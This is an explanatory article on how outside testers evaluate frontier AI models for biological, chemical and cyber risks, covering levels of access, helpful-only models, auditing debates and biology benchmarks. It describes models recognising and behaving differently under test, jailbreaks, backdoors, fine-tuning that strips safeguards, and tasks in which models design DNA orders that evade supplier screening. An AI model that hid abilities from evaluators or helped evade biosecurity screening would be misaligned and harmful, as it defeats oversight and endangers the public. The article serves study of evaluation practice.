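# Testing frontier AI models for biological, chemical and cyber risks without access to model weights

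## What it means to test a model without its weights

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by making a biological or chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. AI developers run these tests on their own models before release, and government institutes and independent organisations now run them too. These outside testers almost always work without the model's weights. They send inputs to a model on the developer's servers and study the outputs. People who do this work disagree about how much the lack of weights limits what outside tests can establish.

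A large language model is a neural network, a very long calculation that takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the text and rerunning the calculation produces an answer. The weights are the numbers in that calculation, many billions of them in the largest models. Training adjusts the weights to improve the predictions, so they store whatever the model has learned about virology or network intrusion. A developer cannot recall leaked weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model unmonitored on rented hardware, inspect any intermediate step, and train it further until it stops refusing requests.

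*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) calls a model closed when outsiders can reach it only through a controlled interface, and open when anyone can download the weights. The controlled interface is usually an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends text over the internet to the developer's machines, which run the model and send text back. The customer can choose some settings and connect the model to tools such as a web browser. The developer controls everything else, and can cap the number of requests, keep logs, put filters around the model or cut the customer off.

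Developers have commercial and security reasons not to share a model's weights. A copy would give a competitor the product of a very expensive training run, and a thief could remove the safeguards. Hurel and colleagues, in a Google-supported study for the defence think tank RUSI, list seven kinds of risk from giving evaluators access, ranging from theft of the model to stolen login credentials. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to help with a cyberattack, but they think developers could manage most of these problems with methods that other industries already use on their auditors.

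### The ladder of access

The names for the levels of model access come from software testing. With black-box access, a tester can send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning, but cannot see the model's internal workings. Grey-box access adds limited information or control, such as token probabilities or the ability to train the model further on the tester's own data. White-box access gives the tester full access to the model's internal states and training signals, whether the tester holds the model or works through a controlled interface.

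At the lowest level of access, the tester can use only the public product, so any danger they find is already in a released product. Most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The tester faces the same filters and usage limits as any customer, and these can hide the model's capabilities.

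At the next level of access, the developer opens a model to testers before release. SecureBio (2026), a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI switched off its biology filters for that week. These filters are separate systems that block dangerous requests or answers. Without them, the model could still refuse requests because of its training, and on some tasks it usually did. A helpful-only model also lacks that training. For the later GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a helpful-only version, which SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) calls "railfree".

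A helpful-only model is still a black box, because the tester sees only its outputs. A model is also a black box when the tester can read its raw written reasoning (its chain of thought), but that reasoning can help explain why the model failed a task. It can help the tester tell a refusal or a poor attempt from a real limit in the model's ability.

When a model gets a multiple-choice question wrong, token probabilities show whether the right option had a 40 per cent chance or almost none. Without them, the tester would need dozens of repeated runs to estimate this. Hosted fine-tuning gives the tester deeper access. The tester uploads examples, the developer's machines train a copy of the model on them, and the tester queries the result. Microsoft's cloud has offered ordinary customers this service for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In an evaluation, testers can use it to draw out abilities that prompting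 misses.

The top level of access is to the model's internal states, the numbers that the network computes on its way to an answer. Anthropic has used them in-house to check its model Claude Mythos Preview for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. The model voiced this suspicion at a rate of 0.8 per cent, while probes of its internal states found unspoken signs of it at a rate of 6.5 per cent. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports these figures and argues that outsiders should have the same access. Apollo tests models for deception and would benefit from such access.

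None of these levels of access requires the weights to leave the developer's machines. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "de facto white-box" for an arrangement in which a tester can run any process on the model through the developer's systems but cannot copy its parameters. According to the paper, this permits every other technique that full white-box access permits. A tester without the weights may therefore have anything from a chat window to nearly complete access, so knowing that a tester lacked the weights tells a reader very little about the quality of the test. Charnock and colleagues warn that a tester with de facto white-box access who sees enough of the internal states and training signals might be able to reconstruct some of the parameters. They report that developers often limit outsiders to black-box access,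 and that proposals for standard access levels and legal rules are still being developed.

Papers also differ on where grey-box access ends and white-box access begins. Casper and colleagues treat all fine-tuning as more than grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the tester's own examples as grey-box access, and reserve "white-box" for testers who can also rewrite the training objective. Hurel and colleagues include training data and development documents in white-box access. It is therefore better to compare evaluations by what the testers could do than by these labels.

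### Ability, willingness and safeguards

A single test result can easily mislead. In one of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio asked the model to design genetic sequences that get past the screening tools of commercial DNA suppliers. The launch candidate, the version OpenAI meant to release, refused. The helpful-only variant of the same model set a new high score, using a known method that SecureBio describes as inconvenient in practice. A tester who had only the launch candidate would have recorded a zero, which is informative about what the model is willing to do but wrong as a measure of what it can do.

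Whether the safeguards hold is a separate question, because users interact with a whole system, which includes filters and instructions as well as the model. After the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio sent it a set of harmless and high-risk biology prompts. The system answered 99 per cent of the harmless prompts and refused 66 per cent of the high-risk ones, while the best systems refuse over 90 per cent of the high-risk ones. These results are only weak evidence of how the safeguards would hold up against a user who works hard to get around them. SecureBio had not systematically tried to get around the safeguards on GPT-5.5, and said it was uncertain whether a highly motivated user could.

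People can also misread a high score as showing how much help any subscriber could get from a model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured models' cyber abilities with the developers' filters switched off. That is the right way to look for a model's maximum ability, but eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* notes that it limits how directly the results apply to normal customer use.

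### The testers, the tests and the thresholds

Developers' own teams do the most testing and have the deepest access. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI ran its full set of safety evaluations, with specialists probing the model's cyber and biology abilities, and gathered feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. Government bodies also test models. Britain's AISI assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and its mandate has centred on national security since 2025. Specialist groups test models too, including SecureBio for biology and the company Irregular for cyber. One person interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) estimated that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations.

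Testers without access to the weights use five main kinds of test. With question sets, they give the model hard problems with known answers and compare its score with that of human experts. SecureBio's virology set has 322 questions. In expert conversations, specialists question the model freely and judge its answers, as three biologists did with GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal that takes many steps to reach. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 such challenges on real software and hardware. In simulated networks, or cyber ranges, the model attempts a whole intrusion. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company in 2 of 10 attempts. In trials with people, two groups do the same task, but only one can use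 the model, and the difference in their success is called the uplift.

A score from any of these is hard to interpret until someone has decided what score would be alarming. Developers therefore set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have promised to add safeguards or restrict release. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, of its members' practice, gives the example of a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so testers look for indirect evidence. They may show that the new model scores below an older one that the developer has already judged safe. They may pick out a skill whose absence would stop most attackers, such as laboratory technique,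 and test whether the model supplies it. The most demanding method is to simulate a large part of the attack from end to end, with harmless stand-ins.

Each route leaves room for judgement. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra meets its "Critical" cyber threshold, meaning that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many "well-protected" systems and develop new attacks on them without a human directing the individual steps. Irregular tested the same model and saw it find and exploit flaws in widely used software. However, the model solved none of the challenges in the hardest tier, and the abilities Irregular observed did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible, but someone had to judge where "well-protected" ends and "fully hardened" begins, because test scores don't define that boundary.

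### An evaluation from start to finish

Suppose that a small nonprofit of biologists and engineers is to test a developer's next model. The work begins with a negotiation. The group asks for a version as close as possible to the one that the public will get, and for a second version without filters or refusal training. It also settles who pays, and that no payment depends on the findings. These are the terms that SecureBio sets out in its published principles. The group would like four weeks. An evaluators' standard called AEF-1 gives 20 business days as often the minimum for independent work, but the developer has a launch date and offers five. (The real case was tighter still: for GPT-6 Astra, NPR reported, OpenAI agreed on five business days with SecureBio, which got four.)

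In an example test, a developer gives engineers a key to its API and the names of two models, but not the weights. The engineers start with the question sets because those run automatically. They put every question to each model ten times, since the answers vary from run to run. They also use a private set of questions that no developer has seen. If a model does much better on the other sets than on the private one, the questions in those sets have probably leaked into its training data.

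By Tuesday the agent tasks are running, and some fail for trivial reasons. One script the model wrote has an indentation error, a kind of mistake SecureBio actually saw with GPT-5.5. The engineers have to decide whether this is a limit of the model or something that another attempt or better tools would fix. Meanwhile, the biologists ask the helpful-only version about their own fields and note where it would have saved an expert time and where it was confidently wrong. On Wednesday the developer sends a newer version of the model. The group can repeat only some of the tests on it, so the final results will come from a mix of versions, and the group has to state in the report which version produced each number.

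Access ends on Friday night. Over the following days, the group compares the scores with those of human experts and earlier models, and assesses what they imply for the developer's threshold. It then sends a draft to the developer. The developer may mark confidential business information for removal, but under SecureBio's principles it may not remove a result because it is unflattering. The group also withholds anything that would help an attacker. The published report lists the versions tested, the dates, the state of the filters and the tests the group had no time to run. Once the model is on sale, the group can send its high-risk prompts to the public version, with every filter back in place, to test the safeguards that users will encounter.

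## Four views of what outside testing can show

Two people can accept every number in the nonprofit's report and still disagree about whether the developer should release the model. One thinks the group tried what a misuser would try and recorded what happened, while the other thinks that failing to find a dangerous ability in five days, from outside, proves very little. A mostly academic group of researchers and a working auditor had this disagreement in early 2024. They were arguing about AI systems of every kind, including hiring tools as well as chatbots, and they disagreed partly because they had different systems in mind.

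### Judging a system by what it does

Casper and colleagues list five limits of black-box access. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who runs the algorithm-auditing firm ORCAA, answered each one in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She said all five were wrong, but then conceded that three were true and denied that they were flaws.

The three points O'Neil conceded are that a black-box tester cannot study the parts of a system separately, that explanations built only from inputs and outputs are often unreliable, and that finding a failure this way gives little help in fixing it. She replies that an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, and that finding the cause and fixing it is work for engineers. In her example, the point of auditing an algorithm from the health company Optum is to show whether it treats Black patients badly. She thinks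 explanations of how an algorithm reasons are almost always nonsense. She also sees a conflict of interest in combining the two jobs, because an auditor who sells repairs has a reason to find problems that are easy to repair.

Casper and colleagues do disagree with O'Neil on the other two points. They argue that testers can't try every possible input, so they rely on rules of thumb about which ones matter. The testers therefore miss failures that ordinary test sets don't trigger, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that someone planted during training). O'Neil replies that she doesn't use rules of thumb, and instead examines all the historical data she can get to see how the system treated actual people.

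The researchers also complain that black-box results can mislead. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on only the tested cases. O'Neil says she doesn't care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes, and that auditors should run a battery of tests.

Her division of labour carries over well to weapons and hacking. If a model can break into a well-defended network, a government can decide whether to worry without knowing which part of the model made that possible. Testing from outside also makes practical sense because people who misuse a closed model work through its interface too and can't see its internal states. A tester with a helpful-only version has an advantage over them, since the tester doesn't have to get past the model's refusals. If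 skilled testers with that advantage try seriously and get nothing dangerous out of the model, most misusers probably won't either.

Misusers can go beyond black-box methods, since some developers sell fine-tuning through the same interface. Attackers can also practise on a different model. Casper and colleagues report that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using full access to an open model, then tried them on the closed ones. A misuser also has months to work, compared with the tester's week.

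Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, make a more careful case for black-box testing. They compare four things a developer could show an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture without its weights, and the finished model. An auditor can establish what a particular model will do only with access to the finished model, because the same data, procedure or architecture can produce many models that behave differently. In their analogy, black-box access lets an auditor crash-test the car, and access to the weights also lets the auditor inspect every component.

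Black-box tests work on models with quite different designs, expose few trade secrets, and let an auditor check a model before release in situations that have not yet come up. Cen and Alur also argue that the staff of a firm under investigation for biased hiring can misreport whom they would have hired, whereas an AI system's answers in an audit are guaranteed to be faithful to its behaviour in practice. That claim now looks too strong, because it fails if a model can recognise a test and behave differently in it. Cen and Alur call black-box access a minimum that is not always sufficient. It cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and Cen and Alur would often give auditors additional information, such as token probabilities.

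O'Neil's method requires records from systems that people already use, and a model that nobody has used yet has none. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which Cen and Alur discuss, allows invented test data only when there are too few real records for a statistically significant result. Before a model's release, testers have to invent all the inputs, since nobody wants to wait for biological attacks to happen before testing for that risk. They therefore fall back on the rules of thumb that Casper and colleagues criticize.

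*Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, from the Oxford Internet Institute, rejects synthetic data as a substitute for real data in discrimination audits. It warns that incomplete data tends to make auditors underestimate disparities, and concludes that people should take a bad finding seriously even when the data behind it is imperfect. Likewise, a test that finds a dangerous ability in an AI model is probably better evidence than a test that finds none.

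O'Neil does not side with developers who want to show outsiders as little as possible. In SuperDataScience's interview *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On*, she says that algorithms are frightening because of secrecy and a lack of accountability, not because they are complex. O'Neil, who used to work in finance, compares bad audits to the AAA ratings on mortgage-backed securities, which she calls mathematical lies. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and O'Neil (2026) discuss where audits risk creating a false sense of security. Her 2024 reply defends black-box auditing with good records, but it does not claim that a week of testing with invented prompts can show that a model is safe.

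### Why a clean result may mean little

In a draft paper on auditing, Le Merrer et al. agree with Casper and colleagues that many black-box attacks are weak. They add that auditors usually work from outside because they can't get inside access. The question is how much this limits the audit.

Casper and colleagues think that lacking access to the weights greatly limits what testers can show, for a reason that is more logical than technical. A tester can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but no finite number of queries can prove that there are none without some assumption about the untried inputs. Suppose that a model never completes a dangerous task in 300 independent attempts. This gives 95 per cent confidence that its success rate is below about 1 per cent, but only for attempts of the same kind, and a misuser will be looking for a different kind that works.

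Access to a model's internals helps testers guide their search for failures. Gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights, can also show how a small change to the input would change the output. An algorithm can use them to find an input that makes the model fail. Some of the prompts found this way look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to think of. Testers can also disturb the model's internal states directly. A model that still behaves well gives stronger assurance than one that has only withstood difficult prompts. Casper and colleagues say that these methods find more problems even in a system that the public will only reach through an interface, which counters the argument that testers need only the access that misusers would have.

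Fine-tuning is most directly relevant to testing for dangerous abilities, because a model that refuses a request may still have the knowledge to answer it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. Testers can therefore miss an ability no matter how many ordinary prompts they try.

Access to a model's internal states might even provide evidence that something is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' opinions. A black-box tester can ask many questions and report that the answers don't seem to pander. A tester with access to the internal states can train a simple program to guess from them whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the program can't do it, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics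 and so can't pander to them. A similar result for knowledge of dangerous biology would be very useful to evaluators. But the program might fail just because it was too simple, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that nobody knows how to analyse large models thoroughly. This is the most attractive part of their case, though in 2024 it was also the furthest from practical use.

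Charnock and colleagues apply the argument to dangerous capability tests. They worry most about false negatives, results that miss a dangerous ability the model has, because a developer may rely on such a result when deciding to release the model. Black-box results depend heavily on which prompts and tools the testers choose. Fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper bound on what the model can do, and experiments on open models suggest that interventions on internal states can uncover abilities that prompting misses. Charnock and colleagues expect wider access, including more time, to reduce false alarms as well, since testers could rerun tests and would have more context for the results.

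They suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access for a model with a significant jump in ability, and white-box access for a step change or when the release decision depends on the results. They also treat a lack of time as a separate problem from a lack of information. They say testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests, and often find only the obvious problems. White-box access would not have helped the nonprofit much if it had no time to use it.

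In May 2026, Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on the auditing of AI companies, added evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as a reason for deeper access. They conclude that evaluators should assume it is always present and always affects black-box results. They want outside testers to have access to the model's internal states, its raw written reasoning, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can dampen a model's internal representation of being in a test, they want outside testers to be able to do so too. In general, they think outside testers should get every kind of access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that it is unnecessary or that something else works as well.

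Their argument concerns loss of control, meaning AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, and deception is the behaviour that worries them most. The argument applies to biology, chemistry and hacking only if models also hide what they know or can do, which is a separate factual question. A model may act more politely when it suspects a test without hiding what it knows about virology.

Testing a model also cannot show whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. Brundage and colleagues, in a paper that AVERI led, point out that public information rarely shows this either. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and say that the top two are not yet feasible. Even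 a simple API test requires some trust in the company, because the tester has to believe that the model answering the queries is the one the company will release.

These arguments come from a fairly small group of people, so their agreement should count for less than that of four independent opinions. Stephen Casper is an author of three of the four works, and Apollo staff co-wrote two of them besides publishing their own. These writers would also use the access themselves, so they have an interest in the outcome as well as first-hand knowledge of what they are missing. Casper and colleagues think a poor audit can be worse than none, because it creates unjustified trust in a system and discourages anyone from looking again.

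### The tests as the weak point

A tester with a copy of the weights would still have to decide what to test, and some critics think evaluations go wrong at this step. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined what eight AI developers had published about their biology tests. Both wrote for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Models had come close to the maximum score on most of the published question sets, developers described many of the other tests too vaguely for outsiders to interpret, and the tests largely left out the physical work of developing a weapon.

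Ho and Berg find low scores reassuring, but they question whether a high score shows that a person could use the model's abilities to cause harm. Casper and colleagues distrust low scores because they question whether a low score shows that the model lacks an ability. These worries are compatible because they concern different steps in the argument. If both are right to worry, a score is weak evidence in either direction.

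Ho and Berg nevertheless thought that one costly decision based on these tests was largely justified. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stronger protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help someone with a basic technical background. The tests had shown that the danger was plausible, which Ho and Berg considered a good enough reason for precaution. They doubted that even laboratory trials with people would fully settle the matter. Such a trial could overstate the danger if the task is too easy or the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, and could understate it if the trial is much shorter than a real attempt.

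In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for the research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) also think that the tests are poor, but they expect the tests to understate the risk. They argue that flawed assessments create a false sense of security. They especially criticise the assessments' reliance on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to put into words and usually learned through practice. Many sceptics think no chatbot can get an amateur past this barrier. Brent and McKelvey reply that a model can put into words what a technical project needs to succeed, and that 2024 models could already guide a motivated user.

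They reached that alarming conclusion through conversations with three models, the simplest kind of access, without studying the models' internal states. Its correctness depends on whether people given accurate guidance can succeed at the work, which conversations can't test. Ho and Berg suspect that sceptics somewhat overrate the importance of hands-on skill, but they leave the question open. White-box access wouldn't answer it either, because the uncertainty is about people and laboratories.

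*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the assumptions built into every test about who would misuse the model, what skills they have and how they would use it. An automated question set can be broad, but it doesn't capture someone who fails and then asks a better question. The results of trials with people depend on whom the organisers recruit and what resources they provide. The paper calls the field "methodologically immature" and proposes that evaluators describe their assumed attackers in much more detail.

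Better access would help with one of these complaints. Ho and Berg could not tell what some developers' tests measured, because the developers had not published the marking scheme or even the range of possible scores. Casper and colleagues call access to this kind of information "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data and the results of internal tests. A developer could share a marking scheme without giving anyone access to the weights.

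### Access as a hazard

Hurel and colleagues say that each deeper level of access makes testing more rigorous but also riskier, and that evaluators ask for some of the most sensitive intellectual property in the technology sector. The dangers they list include outsiders tampering with the model or learning enough from it to rebuild its abilities elsewhere, and access that stays open after the evaluation ends. They recommend following familiar computer security rules by giving evaluators only the access the job requires, sharing information only with those who need it, ending access on a fixed date, and planning as if someone will break in.

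Many of these dangers don't require a dishonest evaluator. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) grades threats to remote testing by how capable an attacker must be and how much the threat depends on someone's motives. Accidentally posting an access key in public ranks lowest on both scales because it takes no skill or malice. Phishing, which tricks an evaluator into revealing a password, requires a moderately advanced attacker. Someone could also learn sensitive details just by studying an evaluation's outputs or logs.

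Some of the access that evaluators most want would also reveal the most about a model. Charnock and colleagues, who favour wider access, acknowledge that a tester can work out facts about a model's size and design from token probabilities alone. A group that tests models for several companies may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. A good evaluation also produces dangerous material, such as a record of which prompts defeated the safeguards. If a model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack, a leak would harm the public as well as the developer. Deeper access might therefore create more risk than it removes if it would help testers find only a few more dangerous abilities.

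Casper and colleagues, who want more access, reply that developers can reduce the risk of leaks to about the level they already accept from common practices by running tests on their own machines, bringing auditors on site and using the confidentiality rules of financial auditing. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to examine nuclear facilities. They also suggest that a developer's own staff may pose a bigger leak risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers. But they concede that, without legal backing, confidentiality rules may bind visiting auditors less firmly than employees.

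Developers have reasons besides security to restrict outside access, though security is the easiest to defend publicly. Casper and colleagues note that a thorough audit could expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to legal liability. They quote Google telling the European Union in 2021, while lobbying on the AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs, and they call this claim unsubstantiated. Hurel and colleagues say that the lack of shared rules leads developers to restrict access, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. Google supported their study, but they do not argue for keeping evaluators out. Their evidence comes mainly from three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, so it is more useful for identifying possible problems than for estimating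 how often they occur.

### Where the views part

The four views have more in common than the papers' titles suggest. None of the writers thinks outside testing is useless, and the main proposals for deeper access would leave the weights on the developer's machines. The writers still disagree about five things.

1. Whether scores predict harm. Brent and McKelvey think that good guidance from a model already makes an attack more likely, while the sceptics whom Ho and Berg describe think that hands-on skill and equipment would stop most people. Trials in which people do the physical work, with and without a model, bear on this. Access to the weights does not.

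2. Whether tests reach the model's full ability. Charnock and colleagues think that prompting leaves too much undiscovered. A defender of black-box testing can answer that whatever skilled testers can't draw out, misusers mostly can't either. Researchers can check by testing the same model with and without deeper access and comparing what they find.

3. Whether a model can hide an ability. Cen and Alur take it that a system behaves in an audit as it does in practice, and Apollo Research and AVERI tell evaluators to assume the reverse. Neither assumption is safe for tests of biology, chemistry or hacking until someone has checked it on those tests.

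4. What a result can justify. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a trial: it starts from a presumption, and the evidence has to be strong enough to overturn it. If regulators presume that a model is safe, a test that finds nothing leaves the presumption standing, and the developer can release. If they presume that it is dangerous, the same result may not be enough. Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 took the cautious presumption. The choice depends on which mistake would be worse, a needless restriction or a missed danger, and better tests can't make that choice for anyone.

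5. What access is worth its cost. An answer would need two estimates, of how many dangerous abilities deeper access would catch that ordinary testing misses, and of how often that access would lead to a theft or a leak. Comparisons on open models can help with the first. The second is harder, because companies have little reason to publicise their own breaches, and a single stolen copy of a dangerous model could outweigh years of safe evaluations.

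## Biology tests: question sets, expert conversations and agent tasks

A biology test always measures something safer and easier than a real attack, so someone has to infer the danger from the score. How sound that inference is depends mostly on choices the test's makers made before testing any model.

### Building a test

Test designers start with a scenario that describes who might do harm and what would normally stop them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting these tests, gives an example in which a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree tries to make one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. In this scenario, specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for many such groups. Developers who accept it should worry if a model gives beginners PhD-level advice on technique. Those who think the main barrier is equipment or fear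 of arrest would want a different test.

Next, the test makers divide the route to a weapon into steps. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a chain that runs from having the idea, through designing, building and testing a biological agent, to releasing it. It covers the release step thinly, relying mainly on questions about the history of biological weapons, because its makers reasonably judged anything more to be too sensitive.

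Publishing questions about how to make a weapon would reveal how to make one, so Li and colleagues test knowledge that leads up to the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it, or is one component of it. They also removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive, and later used them to check whether the published questions were a good substitute. Two open models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the published ones, both before and after the researchers removed hazardous knowledge from the models. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the check covered only two fairly small models and shows only that one set of multiple-choice questions predicts another.

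Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, think that stand-ins for dangerous agents can mislead. Public sources tend to contain less about laboratory work with a tightly controlled bacterium than with a common one, but a good deal about the controlled one's history as a weapon, so a model may have quite different information about the two. The paper's 1,010 prompts can name real agents, and the researchers limit the danger by not writing down any answers. Without those answers, a computer can't mark the responses. In a trial run on one open model, 15 specialists marked 942 responses, with roughly 200 to 400 going to each.

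A model's score of 50 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how people score, so the test makers also pay specialists to take the test. The resulting human baseline depends on whom they hire and how hard those people try. SecureBio's experts often answer only some of the questions in a set, usually those in their specialities.

Li and colleagues published their questions despite the risk that later models would train on them. They thought private tests were holding back research, and they wanted to give others a way to measure unlearning, the process of removing hazardous knowledge from a model.

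The last choice is how to mark the answers. A model that guesses on four-option questions will get a quarter right. Some tests are stricter and require the model to select every correct statement in a list and none of the wrong ones. Ho and Berg note that, on the same virology questions, models do worse in this format than when they choose one option or write an answer in their own words. A low score may therefore reflect the marking as well as what the model knows.

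### What the question sets measure

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 4,157 questions, of which 1,273 cover biology. Ho and Berg think that many of the biology questions resemble a science quiz. Models already did well on them in 2024, when Yi-34B, an open model that is small by today's standards, scored 76.3 per cent. Li and colleagues thought that a model with a low score probably lacked the knowledge to help, but they did not claim that a high score made a model dangerous, because it might not be able to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. A low score could therefore help rule out danger, but current leading models score too highly to be ruled out this way. WMDP can still show whether unlearning has worked. Li and colleagues' own method cut Yi-34B's score to 30.9 per cent, not far above guessing.

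LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model would make a good research assistant. Its questions cover finding facts in papers, reading figures, handling DNA sequences and troubleshooting laboratory protocols. For the troubleshooting questions, FutureHouse put an error into a published protocol and asked the model to find it. Ho and Berg doubt that these invented errors resemble real ones, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

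By 2026 models were close to full marks on parts of LAB-Bench, and some of its creators had built a harder version, *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026). They admit to shortcuts in the original, such as multiple-choice answers and figures shown without the papers they came from. LABBench2 has over 1,900 tasks, requires more answers in the model's own words, and uses longer protocols, some of them unpublished. Accuracy dropped by 26 to 46 per cent, depending on the model and the type of task. The added difficulty will keep the test useful for longer, but the test is no closer to measuring danger, because a model that improves on it is a better assistant for every biologist.

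The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is narrower, with 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment has failed. Many of the questions include images. SecureBio, which led the work, left out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material. The question writers also aimed for questions that nobody could answer by searching the internet. Ho and Berg report that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities.

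That figure is for the full test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, reports results for the text-only questions, on which experts averaged 21.1 per cent. It also lists 279 questions in the full test, rather than 322. Readers comparing VCT scores from two developers should therefore check that both used the same questions.

SecureBio has since added three question sets without images. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers the methods any molecular biology laboratory needs. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test asks about work with pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially worrying. World Class Biology has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of people have, and its markers check each answer against lists of points it must and must not contain. These sets help with a complaint in *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of which biology questions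 models should refuse, that existing biosecurity tests are often small or narrow. Ackerman and colleagues also object that important parts of an attack aren't biology, which the new sets don't address.

### Why the tests aim at unwritten know-how

VCT's focus on practical problems is partly a response to sceptics. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the language models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack beyond what the internet already made possible. VCT has a better chance of addressing that objection because it tests what experienced virologists know but seldom write down. A test of published facts can't address it, since those facts are also on the internet.

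Jonas Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes several kinds of this know-how. An AI assistant would probably do little to replace muscle memory, such as how to handle a pipette. He thinks it could help more with small adjustments to a protocol that people could describe but usually don't, and with know-how spread across specialists in different fields. VCT can only test know-how that can be put into words and pictures, so a high score is evidence that a model has tacit knowledge, but not that it can replace practice at the bench.

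Brent and McKelvey deny that tacit knowledge is the barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and past efforts to write down the steps for making contagious viruses. *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), the working paper behind their RAND publication, adds that the man had no formal expertise. Brent and McKelvey also complain that existing tests overlook the help a model can give to people who already have skills.

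The Norwegian case gives the objection only limited support, because making explosives is different work from growing viruses, and one success doesn't show how many other people tried and failed. Still, the objection makes a low VCT score less reassuring. If written instructions are sometimes enough, a model could do badly on unwritten know-how and still help someone who needed only the written kind. A low VCT score would be more reassuring alongside a low score on a test of plain hazardous knowledge, but no leading model is likely to produce that combination now.

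### Giving the model tools

A question set can't show whether a model can complete a job. Agent tasks come closer, because the model can read error messages and try again. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) has three such tasks, based on steps that someone might take to obtain a hazardous DNA sequence. In one, the model designs short pieces of DNA that join into a longer one. In another, it designs pieces that also get past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. In the third, it writes a program that makes a laboratory robot assemble DNA.

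The model gets a command line, the programming language Python and biology software. It can also search the web on two of the tasks and test its program in a simulator on the robot task. A separate program then checks the submission against fixed criteria and gives partial credit. Each model attempts each task ten times.

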